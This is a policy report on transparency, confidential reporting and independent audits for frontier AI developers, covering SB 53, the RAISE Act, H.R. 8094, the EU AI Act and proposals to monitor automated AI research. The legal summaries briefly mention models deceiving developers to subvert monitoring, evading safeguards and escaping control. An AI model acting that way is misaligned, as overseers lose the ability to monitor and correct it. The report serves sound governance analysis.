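# Transparency and audits for frontier AI companies: compute, funding and independent verification

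## What outsiders can see of frontier AI development

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Several US laws and bills identify them by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and set the threshold at 10^26 operations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) instead uses ability, and counts a system as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best. Under either definition there are few frontier developers, and much of what outsiders know about their work comes from the companies' own statements. Proposals to change that would have developers publish more, report confidentially to governments, admit independent auditors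 or open their financial accounts to inspection.

### Between two releases

Developers first pretrain a model by adjusting its weights, a very large set of numbers, so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text across a vast store of writing and code. They then make the model useful by rewarding good answers and finished tasks, and train it to refuse certain requests. Alongside this training, teams evaluate what the model can do, including things nobody wants it to do, and managers use the results to decide whether to release it and with what safeguards.

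Most spending on computing for research and development goes to work that never becomes a product. Before the final training run, a developer runs experiments at various scales, generates artificial training data and trains models that it will never release. Denain and Wu (2026) give figures for three companies in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and about 10% of that went to the final runs behind released models. The share was about 23% at MiniMax and about 12% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. Final runs could account for a larger share of actual operations than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

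These estimates depend on what information was public about each company. MiniMax and Z.ai had to state their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, and Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from public information about the models. OpenAI had made no such filing, so Epoch AI, the research group that published both analyses, started from reports of the company's total computing bill and subtracted its own estimates for each released model. This method captures failed runs and shelved models only as part of the remainder. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of computing for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, so the remainder may since have grown a great deal.

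Internal use, meaning a company's own use of its models, including unreleased ones, is even harder for outsiders to see. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from the safety organisation Apollo Research, predicts that the most advanced systems will be used first inside the companies that build them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why internal use differs from public use. Employees may use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. The model may have permission to change the company's code, start training runs or direct other AI systems. It may also do much of the company's work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had by then said that AI wrote about 90% of the company's internal code.

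When a company sells a model, outsiders can learn about it from customers' complaints, researchers' tests and rivals' analysis. They have no such sources for models used only inside the company, and Kwon and Casper conclude that regulators cannot reliably find out for themselves which internal systems exist or what they do. Limited release creates a milder form of the same problem. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to make its Claude Mythos Preview model generally available because of the large increase in its capabilities. It instead gave the model to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. Most other people could study the model only through the document Anthropic published about it.

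Anthropic's 2025 results, an operating loss of $8 billion on revenue of $4.6 billion, became public through a leaked filing for its stock market listing. Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, cites them in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* (2026) to argue that safety is ultimately a business decision about where to put money, employees and computing power. Outsiders rarely know how many people work on safety, how much compute those people get, or what terms investors and chip suppliers attached to the funding they provided.

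### What it takes to check a claim

People use the terms "assessing", "evaluating", "auditing" and "verifying" loosely. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) groups them as closely related activities, but they differ in what a reader must take on trust. Suppose, for example, that a developer announces, "We tested this model for cyberattack ability before release."

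The announcement is a disclosure, a company's own statement about itself. It would normally appear in a transparency report, the document that accompanies a new model and sets out its uses, limits and risk assessments (the companies call theirs system cards). Anthropic, for instance, reported in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that the two models had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any it had released. Readers learn something from this, but not whether the company tested the final version or an earlier one, whether the safeguards were on, how hard the testers tried, or which results the company left out. Brundage and colleagues find that public information rarely settles such points.

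Outsiders can evaluate a model themselves, for example by giving it hacking tasks and recording how it does. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reported a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. This is independent evidence about the model, but it doesn't establish whether the company's own testing took place as described. Outside testing also depends on the company's invitation. Anthropic let the institute test Mythos 5 but kept its successor, Mythos 5.1, out of the institute's pre-release testing, as eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026) reported.

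Brundage and colleagues use "verification" to mean confirming whether one specific claim is true. An audit is broader, because an outside party gets access to non-public information, examines it systematically and states a conclusion. For the cyberattack claim, an auditor would ask for the test logs, check that the version in the logs matches the version on sale, compare the dates, interview the people who ran the tests and perhaps rerun some of the tests.

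The auditor could then do a compliance audit, checking whether the company ran the cyber tests promised in its safety framework (its written plan for assessing and reducing severe risks). Alternatively, the auditor could do an adequacy assessment, judging whether those tests and safeguards were good enough. The choice matters a lot because a company with an undemanding framework could easily pass a compliance audit. In both cases, the public trusts the auditor instead of the company, and the auditor still has to trust that the logs are genuine, though how much depends on the depth of the audit.

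Could anyone confirm the claim without trusting the company at all? Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a small working version. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The procedure runs like this:

1. The sealed area starts up from software that anyone can inspect, and the hardware signs a record of what it started.
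2. The developer sends in its model in encrypted form, and the auditor sends in the test questions and the scoring code the same way. Neither party sees the other's material.
3. The test runs inside, and only an overall score comes out.
4. The hardware signs a statement that ties the score to a hash of the model and a hash of the test, and the statement goes into a public log. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if a single weight changes.
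5. Later, a customer's software can check that the model answering its questions has the same fingerprint as the model in the log.

The signed statement therefore means that this exact model got this score on this exact test. The prototype ran a small open model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compressed to fit, on three ordinary benchmarks, none of them about hacking. It processed about 2 tokens (word fragments) per second, compared with 202 on a normal graphics chip, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. Schnabl and colleagues expect the right hardware to reduce the overhead to as little as five times. Everyone must still trust the maker of the sealed hardware, in this case Amazon.

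Another approach uses zero-knowledge proofs, which prove mathematically that a computation gave a certain result without revealing what went into it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes early work that uses such proofs to confirm that the model in service is the one an auditor examined. The proofs are slower still, by orders of magnitude. With either method, someone still has to judge whether the test was a good measure of cyberattack ability.

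### Who receives the information, and what they can do with it

The usefulness of a fact about a company depends on who has it. Publication reaches everyone who might catch a weak or false claim: rival developers, academics, journalists, business customers, and the company's own employees, who know whether the published account matches what they saw at work. They can criticize the company or compare it with others, and customers can take their business elsewhere. Publication also reaches criminals and foreign intelligence services. For that reason, as Brundage and colleagues point out, developers already withhold details of how a model might help with biological or chemical weapons, and few critics object.

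A government can receive information that should not be made public, and can act on it by opening an investigation, imposing a fine or warning other agencies. But it may not know what to ask for. Kwon and Casper find that under California's and New York's laws, officials receive quarterly summaries of the risks of internal use but not the underlying test data, so they have little to check a reassuring summary against.

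An auditor sees more than any other outsider but has the least power to act alone, and it cannot stop a release. It produces a conclusion that others can rely on without seeing the confidential information behind it. The value of that conclusion depends on whether a regulator, customer or insurer has made a decision conditional on it.

Investors can withhold money or charge more for it. Securities law also gives them a protection that the general public lacks, by penalising companies that mislead them about material facts, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. Insurers are in a similar position. Some currently exclude AI-related harm from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues expect that audits would give insurers the data to price it. But investors have little reason to care about risks that fall on strangers and never cost the company money.

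### From pledges to laws

The companies have already promised something close to the cyberattack claim. In July 2023 seven leading developers made voluntary commitments at the White House, including internal and external security testing before release (CNAS, a Washington think tank, 2023). In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made developers report large training runs to it. That year California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have mandated outside audits. He then convened an expert group (Lawfare), which issued *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025 with the motto "trust but verify". That September California enacted SB 53, which covers published safety frameworks and incident reports. New York followed with the RAISE Act in December 2025, and Illinois passed a law in 2026. Federal measures have remained voluntary.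 An executive order of June 2026 called for a framework under which developers would give the government access to models up to thirty days before release, but did not oblige them to do so (De Mooy 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). On 29 September 2026 six companies, the five above and the chipmaker Nvidia, signed a White House accord on internal controls and independent audits. In December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

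### Where the positions part

Supporters of self-regulation think the accord is about the right instrument. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it a positive step in many ways but lists questions it leaves open. President Trump described it as "morally binding", according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball, 2026). Martin objects to the wording, in which the companies "believe" that each of them "should" adopt controls and audits, because nobody can break a promise of that form.

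A second camp wants the law to require publication and, for now, not much more. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that the technology changes too fast for detailed rules, so regulation should start with mandatory transparency. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning behind California's version. Lawmakers may lock in bad policy if they act early or be too late if they wait, so a law that produces evidence is worth having even if it settles little else. Singer and colleagues also want government bodies to be able to check what the companies report.

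The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves enforcement dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. One remedy is confidential reporting to officials. Kwon and Casper note that nuclear plants have government inspectors on site and that drug companies submit their trial plans before testing begins. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors with deep access, partly because they doubt that governments alone will have the expertise or speed. Others would start by requiring developers to disclose their owners, funding and accounts, because they think a budget is harder to misrepresent than a safety plan.

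Much of this disagreement is about facts. Confidential reports on compute are worth demanding if outsiders can count a company's chips and trace what they did; otherwise, the reports must be taken on trust. The case for publication depends on whether companies behave differently once they must disclose, and finance and medicine have decades of experience with that. The case for private audits depends on whether auditors can stay independent of the companies that choose and pay them. Opponents also object to the cost, the risk of leaks and the chance that large developers will shape the rules to suit themselves. Confirming that a company ran a test establishes very little if the test is poor, and this doubt applies to every form of outside checking, including the sealed-hardware kind. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that it remains very hard to build evaluations that reliably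 measure what the assessor wants to know.

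## The case for publishing safety plans and test results

There is still no agreed way to measure how dangerous a frontier model is, so supporters of mandatory publication argue that officials who wrote detailed safety rules today would be guessing. They say developers know their own models best and mostly have safety plans already, so the law should require them to publish those plans and their test results, and penalize them if they break a plan or lie about it. Outsiders could then compare companies, and lawmakers would learn what a stricter rule should contain.

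Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposes rules close to what became law in California. Anthropic expects agreed safety standards to take anywhere from months to years, and thinks rigid government standards would backfire because evaluation methods go out of date within months. In the interim, it would require the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, certify that they are following them, and publish a system card with each model. Lying about compliance would be illegal. Anthropic's example thresholds were annual revenue of about $100 million, or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. Because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft already had plans of this kind, the proposal was easy for Anthropic to support, and a law would mostly standardize existing practice and stop developers from abandoning it later.

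Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later joined the White House, had disagreed over California's SB 1047. Weeks after its veto, they set out what they could agree on in the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They worried that because frontier companies now rarely published their research, the public couldn't sensibly debate what to regulate, and a company could build a system of world-changing ability more or less in secret.

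Kokotajlo and Ball propose that a company announce when it first sees a major new capability in a model, even if the model is still in development, without revealing how it achieved it. A federal institute could pass on the news without naming the company. They also propose that companies publish the goals and principles they train models to follow, partly so that users can tell intended behavior from a fault. Companies would also publish their safety cases, which are their arguments that a model will not cause a catastrophe. A regulator would not have to approve these, but other scientists could look for flaws in them. Finally, they propose whistleblower protections similar to those in SB 1047.

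*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* bases its case for disclosure partly on the history of the tobacco and oil industries. In 1954 tobacco manufacturers paid for public statements that stressed doubt, while research they funded privately confirmed the danger. ExxonMobil's researchers modeled future warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly called such projections uncertain or speculative. The report doesn't attribute the same motives to AI companies, but it concludes that the people who know most about a product's risks may have reasons to keep quiet. It also concludes that requiring disclosure need not be a large burden, since companies already produce much of the information for their own use.

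The report acknowledges that the tobacco example also counts against relying on disclosure alone, since cigarette companies went on confusing the public after independent studies had linked smoking to lung cancer. The "verify" in the report's motto therefore refers to outside risk assessment, legal protection for independent testers, and whistleblowers. California enacted most of the "trust" half of the motto but much less of the "verify" half.

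### What SB 53 requires

GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the law, which has been in force since January 2026 and defines two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model above the 10^26 threshold, including compute used for later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A research company with billions in funding and no product would count as large under Anthropic's spending test but not under California's revenue test.

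*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that statutes should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. SB 53 combines these approaches. A company comes under the law because of the compute used for a single model, but most of its duties then depend on its size and concern its conduct.

Those duties concern "catastrophic risk", defined narrowly as the risk that a frontier model will contribute materially, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. The risk counts only if the model contributes by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. Lost share value doesn't count as damage.

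A large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, among them how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The law doesn't prescribe a test or set a danger threshold. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within thirty days.

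Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. Smaller developers need only describe the product, including its release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and other steps taken to follow the framework. A system card can serve as the report. "Deploy" means making the model available to a third party, so a model used only inside the company needs no transparency report. For internal use, a large developer instead sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any risk assessment, every three months or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing.

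Frontier developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the definition requires actual harm. If a thief copied a model's weights, the company would not have to report the theft to California unless someone was hurt or a catastrophe followed. No harm is required if a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

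A company may redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. For large companies, the ban also covers statements about compliance with their own frameworks. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.

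The whistleblower section protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over them or the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken this law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that retaliation probably contributed to their dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

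Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which reach $1 million per violation depending on severity. The suit can be over a missing or non-compliant document, a false statement, an unreported incident, or a failure to follow the company's own framework. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a frontier developer below the revenue threshold has duties but faces no civil penalty under it.

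### What came out before passage

SB 1047 would have gone much further than SB 53. It would have mandated outside audits, prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, and required developers to be able to shut down a dangerous model. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it was not grounded in empirical analysis of AI systems and that its focus on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". SB 53 kept the focus on large models but dropped most of SB 1047's controls.

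Legislators then cut the bill further to meet opponents' concerns. They removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also took contractors out of the whistleblower section and limited several kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. The confidential summaries replaced a requirement that companies publish risk assessments for models they use internally. By the time of the committee's analysis in September 2025, Anthropic supported the bill, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet opposed it unless amended. The committee noted that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the latest cuts.

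### New York and Congress

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that when Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act, she complained in a memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the agreed amendments on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, follows California's law closely, often word for word. It also cuts the penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final act omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections that were in earlier drafts.

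California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each topic in its framework, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* treats these duties as identical, but the small difference in wording could matter. New York also puts a new office within its financial regulator in charge, and that office can write rules and consider further reporting or publication requirements. A developer needs the office's agreement to send its internal-use summaries less often than every three months. Developers must also file a statement of their owners.

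In March 2026, Representatives Don Beyer, Mike Lawler and Sara Jacobs introduced H.R. 8094, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026). Beyer described the aim as avoiding both Europe's heavy touch and "the Wild West", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*. The bill would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) write disclosure rules covering where a model's training data came from, how much computing power it took to train and run, and how it performs on questions about medicine, weapons, elections, lending and other fields. It doesn't require a safety plan, and it exempts fully open-source models. Industry has asked for one federal rule to replace the state ones, but the bill has no clause overriding state law. As of late August, LegiScan's *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act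 of 2026* (2026) showed no action since the bill was referred to committee.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | H.R. 8094 (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Over 10^26 operations; fuller duties above $500 million revenue | Same | Over 10^26 operations, or 10 million monthly users or downloads, or high-risk abilities |
| Safety plan | Publish and follow | Publish "in detail" and follow | None |
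| Training data and compute | Not required | Not required | Required |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | None; only a description of procedures |
| Redaction of trade secrets | Allowed | Allowed | Not among the permitted grounds |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | As for breaches of FTC rules |

### How well the premises hold

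Few dispute that developers know more about their models than officials do, but developers may still not know enough, or may not report what they know honestly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* says developers on their own are inadequate to the task of understanding the risks. Thousands of outsiders are willing to look for flaws, far more than any company has on its own team, and they bring different backgrounds and have no commercial tie to the company. Developers' expertise is a good reason to let them draft their own safety plans, but a much weaker reason to let them be the only judges of those plans.

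The worry that rules will go out of date is fair. A statute that named a particular benchmark in 2024 would probably require the wrong test by now. But legislators have options between naming a test and leaving everything to the company, most obviously letting an agency update the rules. An earlier draft of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust who was covered. Under the final law, the Department of Technology sends the legislature recommendations once a year, and lawmakers must pass a new bill to act on them. Anyone worried only about outdated rules should have preferred the draft. New York's office, which can make rules, addresses that worry better.

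The California Report also cites building codes as a success, although they are highly prescriptive, specifying even the height of a stair. Officials keep revising them, and homes still get built. But builders and officials reached that balance through a lot of trial and error, with a technology that changes slowly, so the example doesn't show that detailed rules would work for AI now.

The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores how much developers make public, gave major developers an average of 47% for disclosing risks and 31% for disclosing what they do about them. California's SB 53 makes some of this disclosure compulsory, but it adopts only two of Kokotajlo and Ball's four measures, whistleblower protection and a limited form of the published safety case. It does not require companies to announce a new capability when it first appears or to publish the goals they train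 a model to follow.

The transparency report also covers only assessments that the company carried out under its own framework. It need not include internal studies that the framework did not require, which are the nearest equivalent to the tobacco companies' private research. If such a study found something alarming, the law would bar the company from making materially misleading claims about the risk but would not require it to publish the study.

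Comparison is also harder than the argument implies. The Assembly committee observed that system cards vary so widely in detail that some models can look safer than they are, but SB 53 sets no common standard for them. H.R. 8094 would make comparison easier by putting the information on a central FTC website in machine-readable form.

### Holding a company to its own plan

Under SB 53, California clearly has the legal power to hold a company to a safety framework the company wrote itself. Failing to follow the framework is a violation even if nobody was harmed and nobody lied. Before SB 53, these frameworks were voluntary. This change is the strongest support for the claim, made by those who favor publication, that it offers more than press releases.

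How much a published safety plan commits a company to depends on its wording. Suppose one company writes that it will test the final version of every model for cyberattack ability, with safeguards switched off, before release. Another writes that it evaluates its models for relevant risks as appropriate. A court could decide whether the first company broke its promise, but would probably struggle to do so for the second because the wording is so vague.

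A company can also change the plan. Under SB 53 it has thirty days after a material change to publish the new version, so it could drop a commitment, release a model, and tell the public about the change afterwards. Defenders would reply that the company must still give its reasons in public, and that a plan nobody could revise would be worse, since its tests would soon be out of date. Those points are reasonable, but a rule that changes take effect only on publication would still have let companies revise their plans, and would have stopped them from acting on a change before disclosing it.

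Companies also have an incentive to be vague. Loose promises carry almost none of the liability risk that precise ones do, so a company's lawyers will tend to prefer them. SB 53 makes this slightly worse because its good-faith exemption covers false statements but not failures to comply, so a company that honestly meant to run a promised test but missed it has still broken the law.

The first reply is that the penalty is too small to change how companies write their plans. Suppose a company sees a one-in-ten chance of missing a promised test, and an even chance that the attorney general would find out. Its expected fine is then at most $50,000. But a fine too small to make companies write vaguely is also too small to make them keep a costly promise, so accepting this reply means giving up much of the claim that the plans can be enforced. The embarrassment of a lawsuit probably matters more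 than the fine, and it encourages companies both to keep their promises and to make fewer of them.

Anthropic's proposal would make it illegal for a company to lie about its compliance, in order to focus enforcement on purposeful misconduct. A company that fell short of an ambitious plan and said so would be safe from enforcement, so it would have less reason to weaken the plan. The drawback is that a company could fall short every year without penalty, as long as it admitted it.

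Supporters also expect companies to protect their reputations. The California Report predicts that once outsiders can see and verify safety practices, companies will compete to have better ones, because any lapse would be apparent. On that view, even a vague plan is informative, since it shows customers and lawmakers which company would not commit. This effect depends on readers who can tell a weak plan from a strong one, and on someone to verify the practices. The audits that California took out would have provided that verification.

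A legislature could instead require more detail, as New York has begun to do. That would reduce the vagueness, but someone would have to decide which tests companies must describe and in how much detail, and those decisions start to resemble the government standards that this camp set out to avoid. The Constitution also limits what companies can be made to disclose. The California Report advises that courts are more likely to uphold a compulsory disclosure when it is "purely factual and uncontroversial" than when it is "highly subjective". A requirement to state which tests a company ran is therefore more likely to survive a legal challenge than a requirement to state whether its safeguards are good enough.

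### Employees as a check

SB 53 relies heavily on employees to reveal broken promises, so it matters which reports the law protects. Many whistleblower laws protect people only when they report something illegal, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points out that releasing a model without following the company's own safety policy may be dangerous but legal. SB 53 closes much of that gap by making it a violation for a company to breach its framework, so a safety researcher who reports a skipped test has legal protection. Anthropic's proposed ban on false statements would work similarly, by making them a violation that employees could report under existing whistleblower laws.

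This protection depends on what the plan promises. If the framework never promised the test, skipping it is not a violation, and the researcher has to rely on the other ground, a specific and substantial danger, which is harder to show. Engineers outside the risk team can't use that ground under SB 53, although California's general labor law still protects them when they report violations. Amendments removed contractors from the section. New York did not write a whistleblower section, so an employee there who sees a company ignore its published framework must rely on other laws for protection.

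## The case for confidential reports to government

A public document can't safely explain how a model helped a tester plan a cyberattack, or how a company guards its model weights. Companies also won't tell their rivals that they plan an unusually large training run. Supporters of confidential reporting want officials to get these facts early. Otherwise, they argue, a government learns of a dangerous capability at about the same time as the people who would misuse it.

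The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* bases its case for confidential reports on timing. Abilities such as offensive hacking can emerge unpredictably while a model is still in development, so the Federation wants Congress to set up a system that warns defenders before the news is announced or leaks. Kokotajlo and Ball, by contrast, would have the public learn that a new capability exists.

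Supporters of confidential reports can point to June 2026, when the US government used export controls to stop Anthropic from offering its Mythos 5 and Fable models, then pressed OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called this an overreaction to predictable concerns and described the approvals as an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS. But Khan blamed a lack of preparation and expert hiring, which reports alone would not have fixed. Officials improvised even though the Commerce Department already had agreements, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for access to both companies' major new models before release.

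### The rule that Commerce proposed in 2024

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required the Commerce Department to collect reports from the companies building the most powerful models. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent companies a mandatory survey in January 2024, and that September it proposed a standing rule in the Federal Register (2024).

A training run of more than 10^26 operations would have triggered a report. So would acquiring or building a computing cluster with a theoretical speed above 10^20 operations per second and internal connections faster than 300 gigabits per second. A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations, or about a month at 40% of that speed. The cluster threshold would therefore have covered owners of machines that could complete a reportable run in a few weeks.

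The reporting would have worked like this:

1. Four times a year, on the 15th of January, April, July and October, a company would email the bureau a list of its reportable activities, including any it planned for the next six months.
2. The bureau would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them.
3. If the answers were incomplete, the company would have 14 days to resubmit them. Follow-up questions had a deadline of seven days.
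4. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

The questions had to cover the company's current and planned training, who owned and held the model weights, and how the company protected both. They also had to cover the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. The bureau could ask about anything else relevant to the model's safety or to national security. Officials might have heard about a training run six months before it began, and California's and New York's laws don't provide for such early notice.

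The legal basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president collect information from industry to assess whether it can support the national defense. Commerce therefore had to explain why general-purpose AI models belong in a survey of defense industry, and it argued that makers of military equipment, signals intelligence devices and cybersecurity software would build on these models, so the government needed to know whether they were reliable and hard to steal. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), Alan Estevez, then the under secretary in charge, presented the rule as an extension of the bureau's long practice of surveying defense suppliers. The act also forbids officials to publish the answers unless the president determines that withholding them is contrary to the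 national defense.

The reporting burden looked small. The Commerce Department thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and estimated that reporting would take all of them together 5,000 hours a year. With 15 companies, that comes to about 330 hours each, or two months of one employee's time.

The rule never took effect. It was still a proposal in mid-November 2024, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Congress had never told Commerce to collect these reports, so revoking the order was enough to end the effort.

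### Reports to the EU's AI Office

The European Union put its reporting duties in legislation, the AI Act. Under the Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, is presumed to pose "systemic risk", though its provider can argue otherwise. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies plan how much compute a large run will use before they start it, so the Commission can receive the notice before training ends.

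Most of the detail reaches officials through the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that gives companies a recognized way to show they comply with the act. Companies that sign it give the Commission's AI Office their safety framework, and then a "model report" on each covered model by the time it goes on the market. The report describes the model, gives its evaluation results and explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. The AI Office receives the full text, apart from anything that national security law protects. Under the code, companies need to publish only summaries, and only where publication would help to assess or reduce the risk.

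Signatories also report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. The deadline for reporting a theft of model weights is five days, whereas California's law requires a report of such a theft only if harm follows.

### Reports on the automation of AI research

Neither the 2024 rule nor the EU threshold measures how much of a company's research its own AI systems do. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) treats this as the fact officials most need. In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, ARI argues that automated research could speed up every other risk and move too fast for any fixed schedule for updating safety standards. Human oversight also tends to shrink as automation grows. The companies hold the evidence and have commercial reasons not to disclose it.

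ARI's proposal covers developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It borrows its timetable from the reports that listed companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Developers would report every quarter, and also within four business days of discovering a material change in how far they have automated their research. The reports would include:

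- the share of compute that goes to autonomous AI work, for each of several broad categories of research
- the share of the AI's output that a human examined
- whether people can and do step in before the AI's work enters the wider research process
- whether the volume and speed of that work still let a supervisor check each separate action
- whether the supervisor has the information and resources to verify that the system is safe
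- whether the review procedures keep people in material control of autonomous decisions
- as a supplement, the company's own estimates, such as how many hours of a researcher's time the AI's work is equivalent to

An inspector could check the first two against company records, but the next four require judgment. A company could answer "yes" to all four in good faith even if its reviewers approved nearly everything they saw. "Autonomous" also needs a definition, because an AI system that works alone for a day and then asks for approval might or might not qualify. ARI leaves such measurement rules to the regulator.

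Filings would be confidential, with public summaries only for the category covering safety, evaluation and oversight. The government would publish an annual report combining the companies' data. Penalties would apply to knowingly false statements but never to a truthful disclosure alone.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on a similar proposal from OpenAI, Fatima Khan (2026) points out that the field does not yet have an agreed definition or measure of recursive self-improvement, the process by which AI speeds up its own development. Khan therefore doubts that anyone can enforce a duty to monitor it. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), finds no consensus on whether progress will accelerate or level off. It warns that new data may not settle the question because the two sides assume different things about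 how AI research works, but it still considers better access to indicators valuable.

ARI's list mostly avoids this problem, since a company can count compute and reviewed outputs without knowing whether a feedback loop exists. Suppose a developer reported that the autonomous share of its research compute had risen from 10% to 60% in two quarters while the share of outputs that people checked had halved. Officials would have good reason to ask about oversight, whatever the figures implied about the speed of progress.

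The four-day filings depend more on definitions, because someone must decide what counts as a material change. A bill before the U.S. Congress, S. 4656, has a broad list of concerning model behavior that includes deception, evading safeguards, and materially greater ability in hacking or automated AI research. A broad list covers more behavior, but it gives companies more room to argue about whether a particular result belongs on it. Khan cites a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after it passed.

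### Giving officials the model itself

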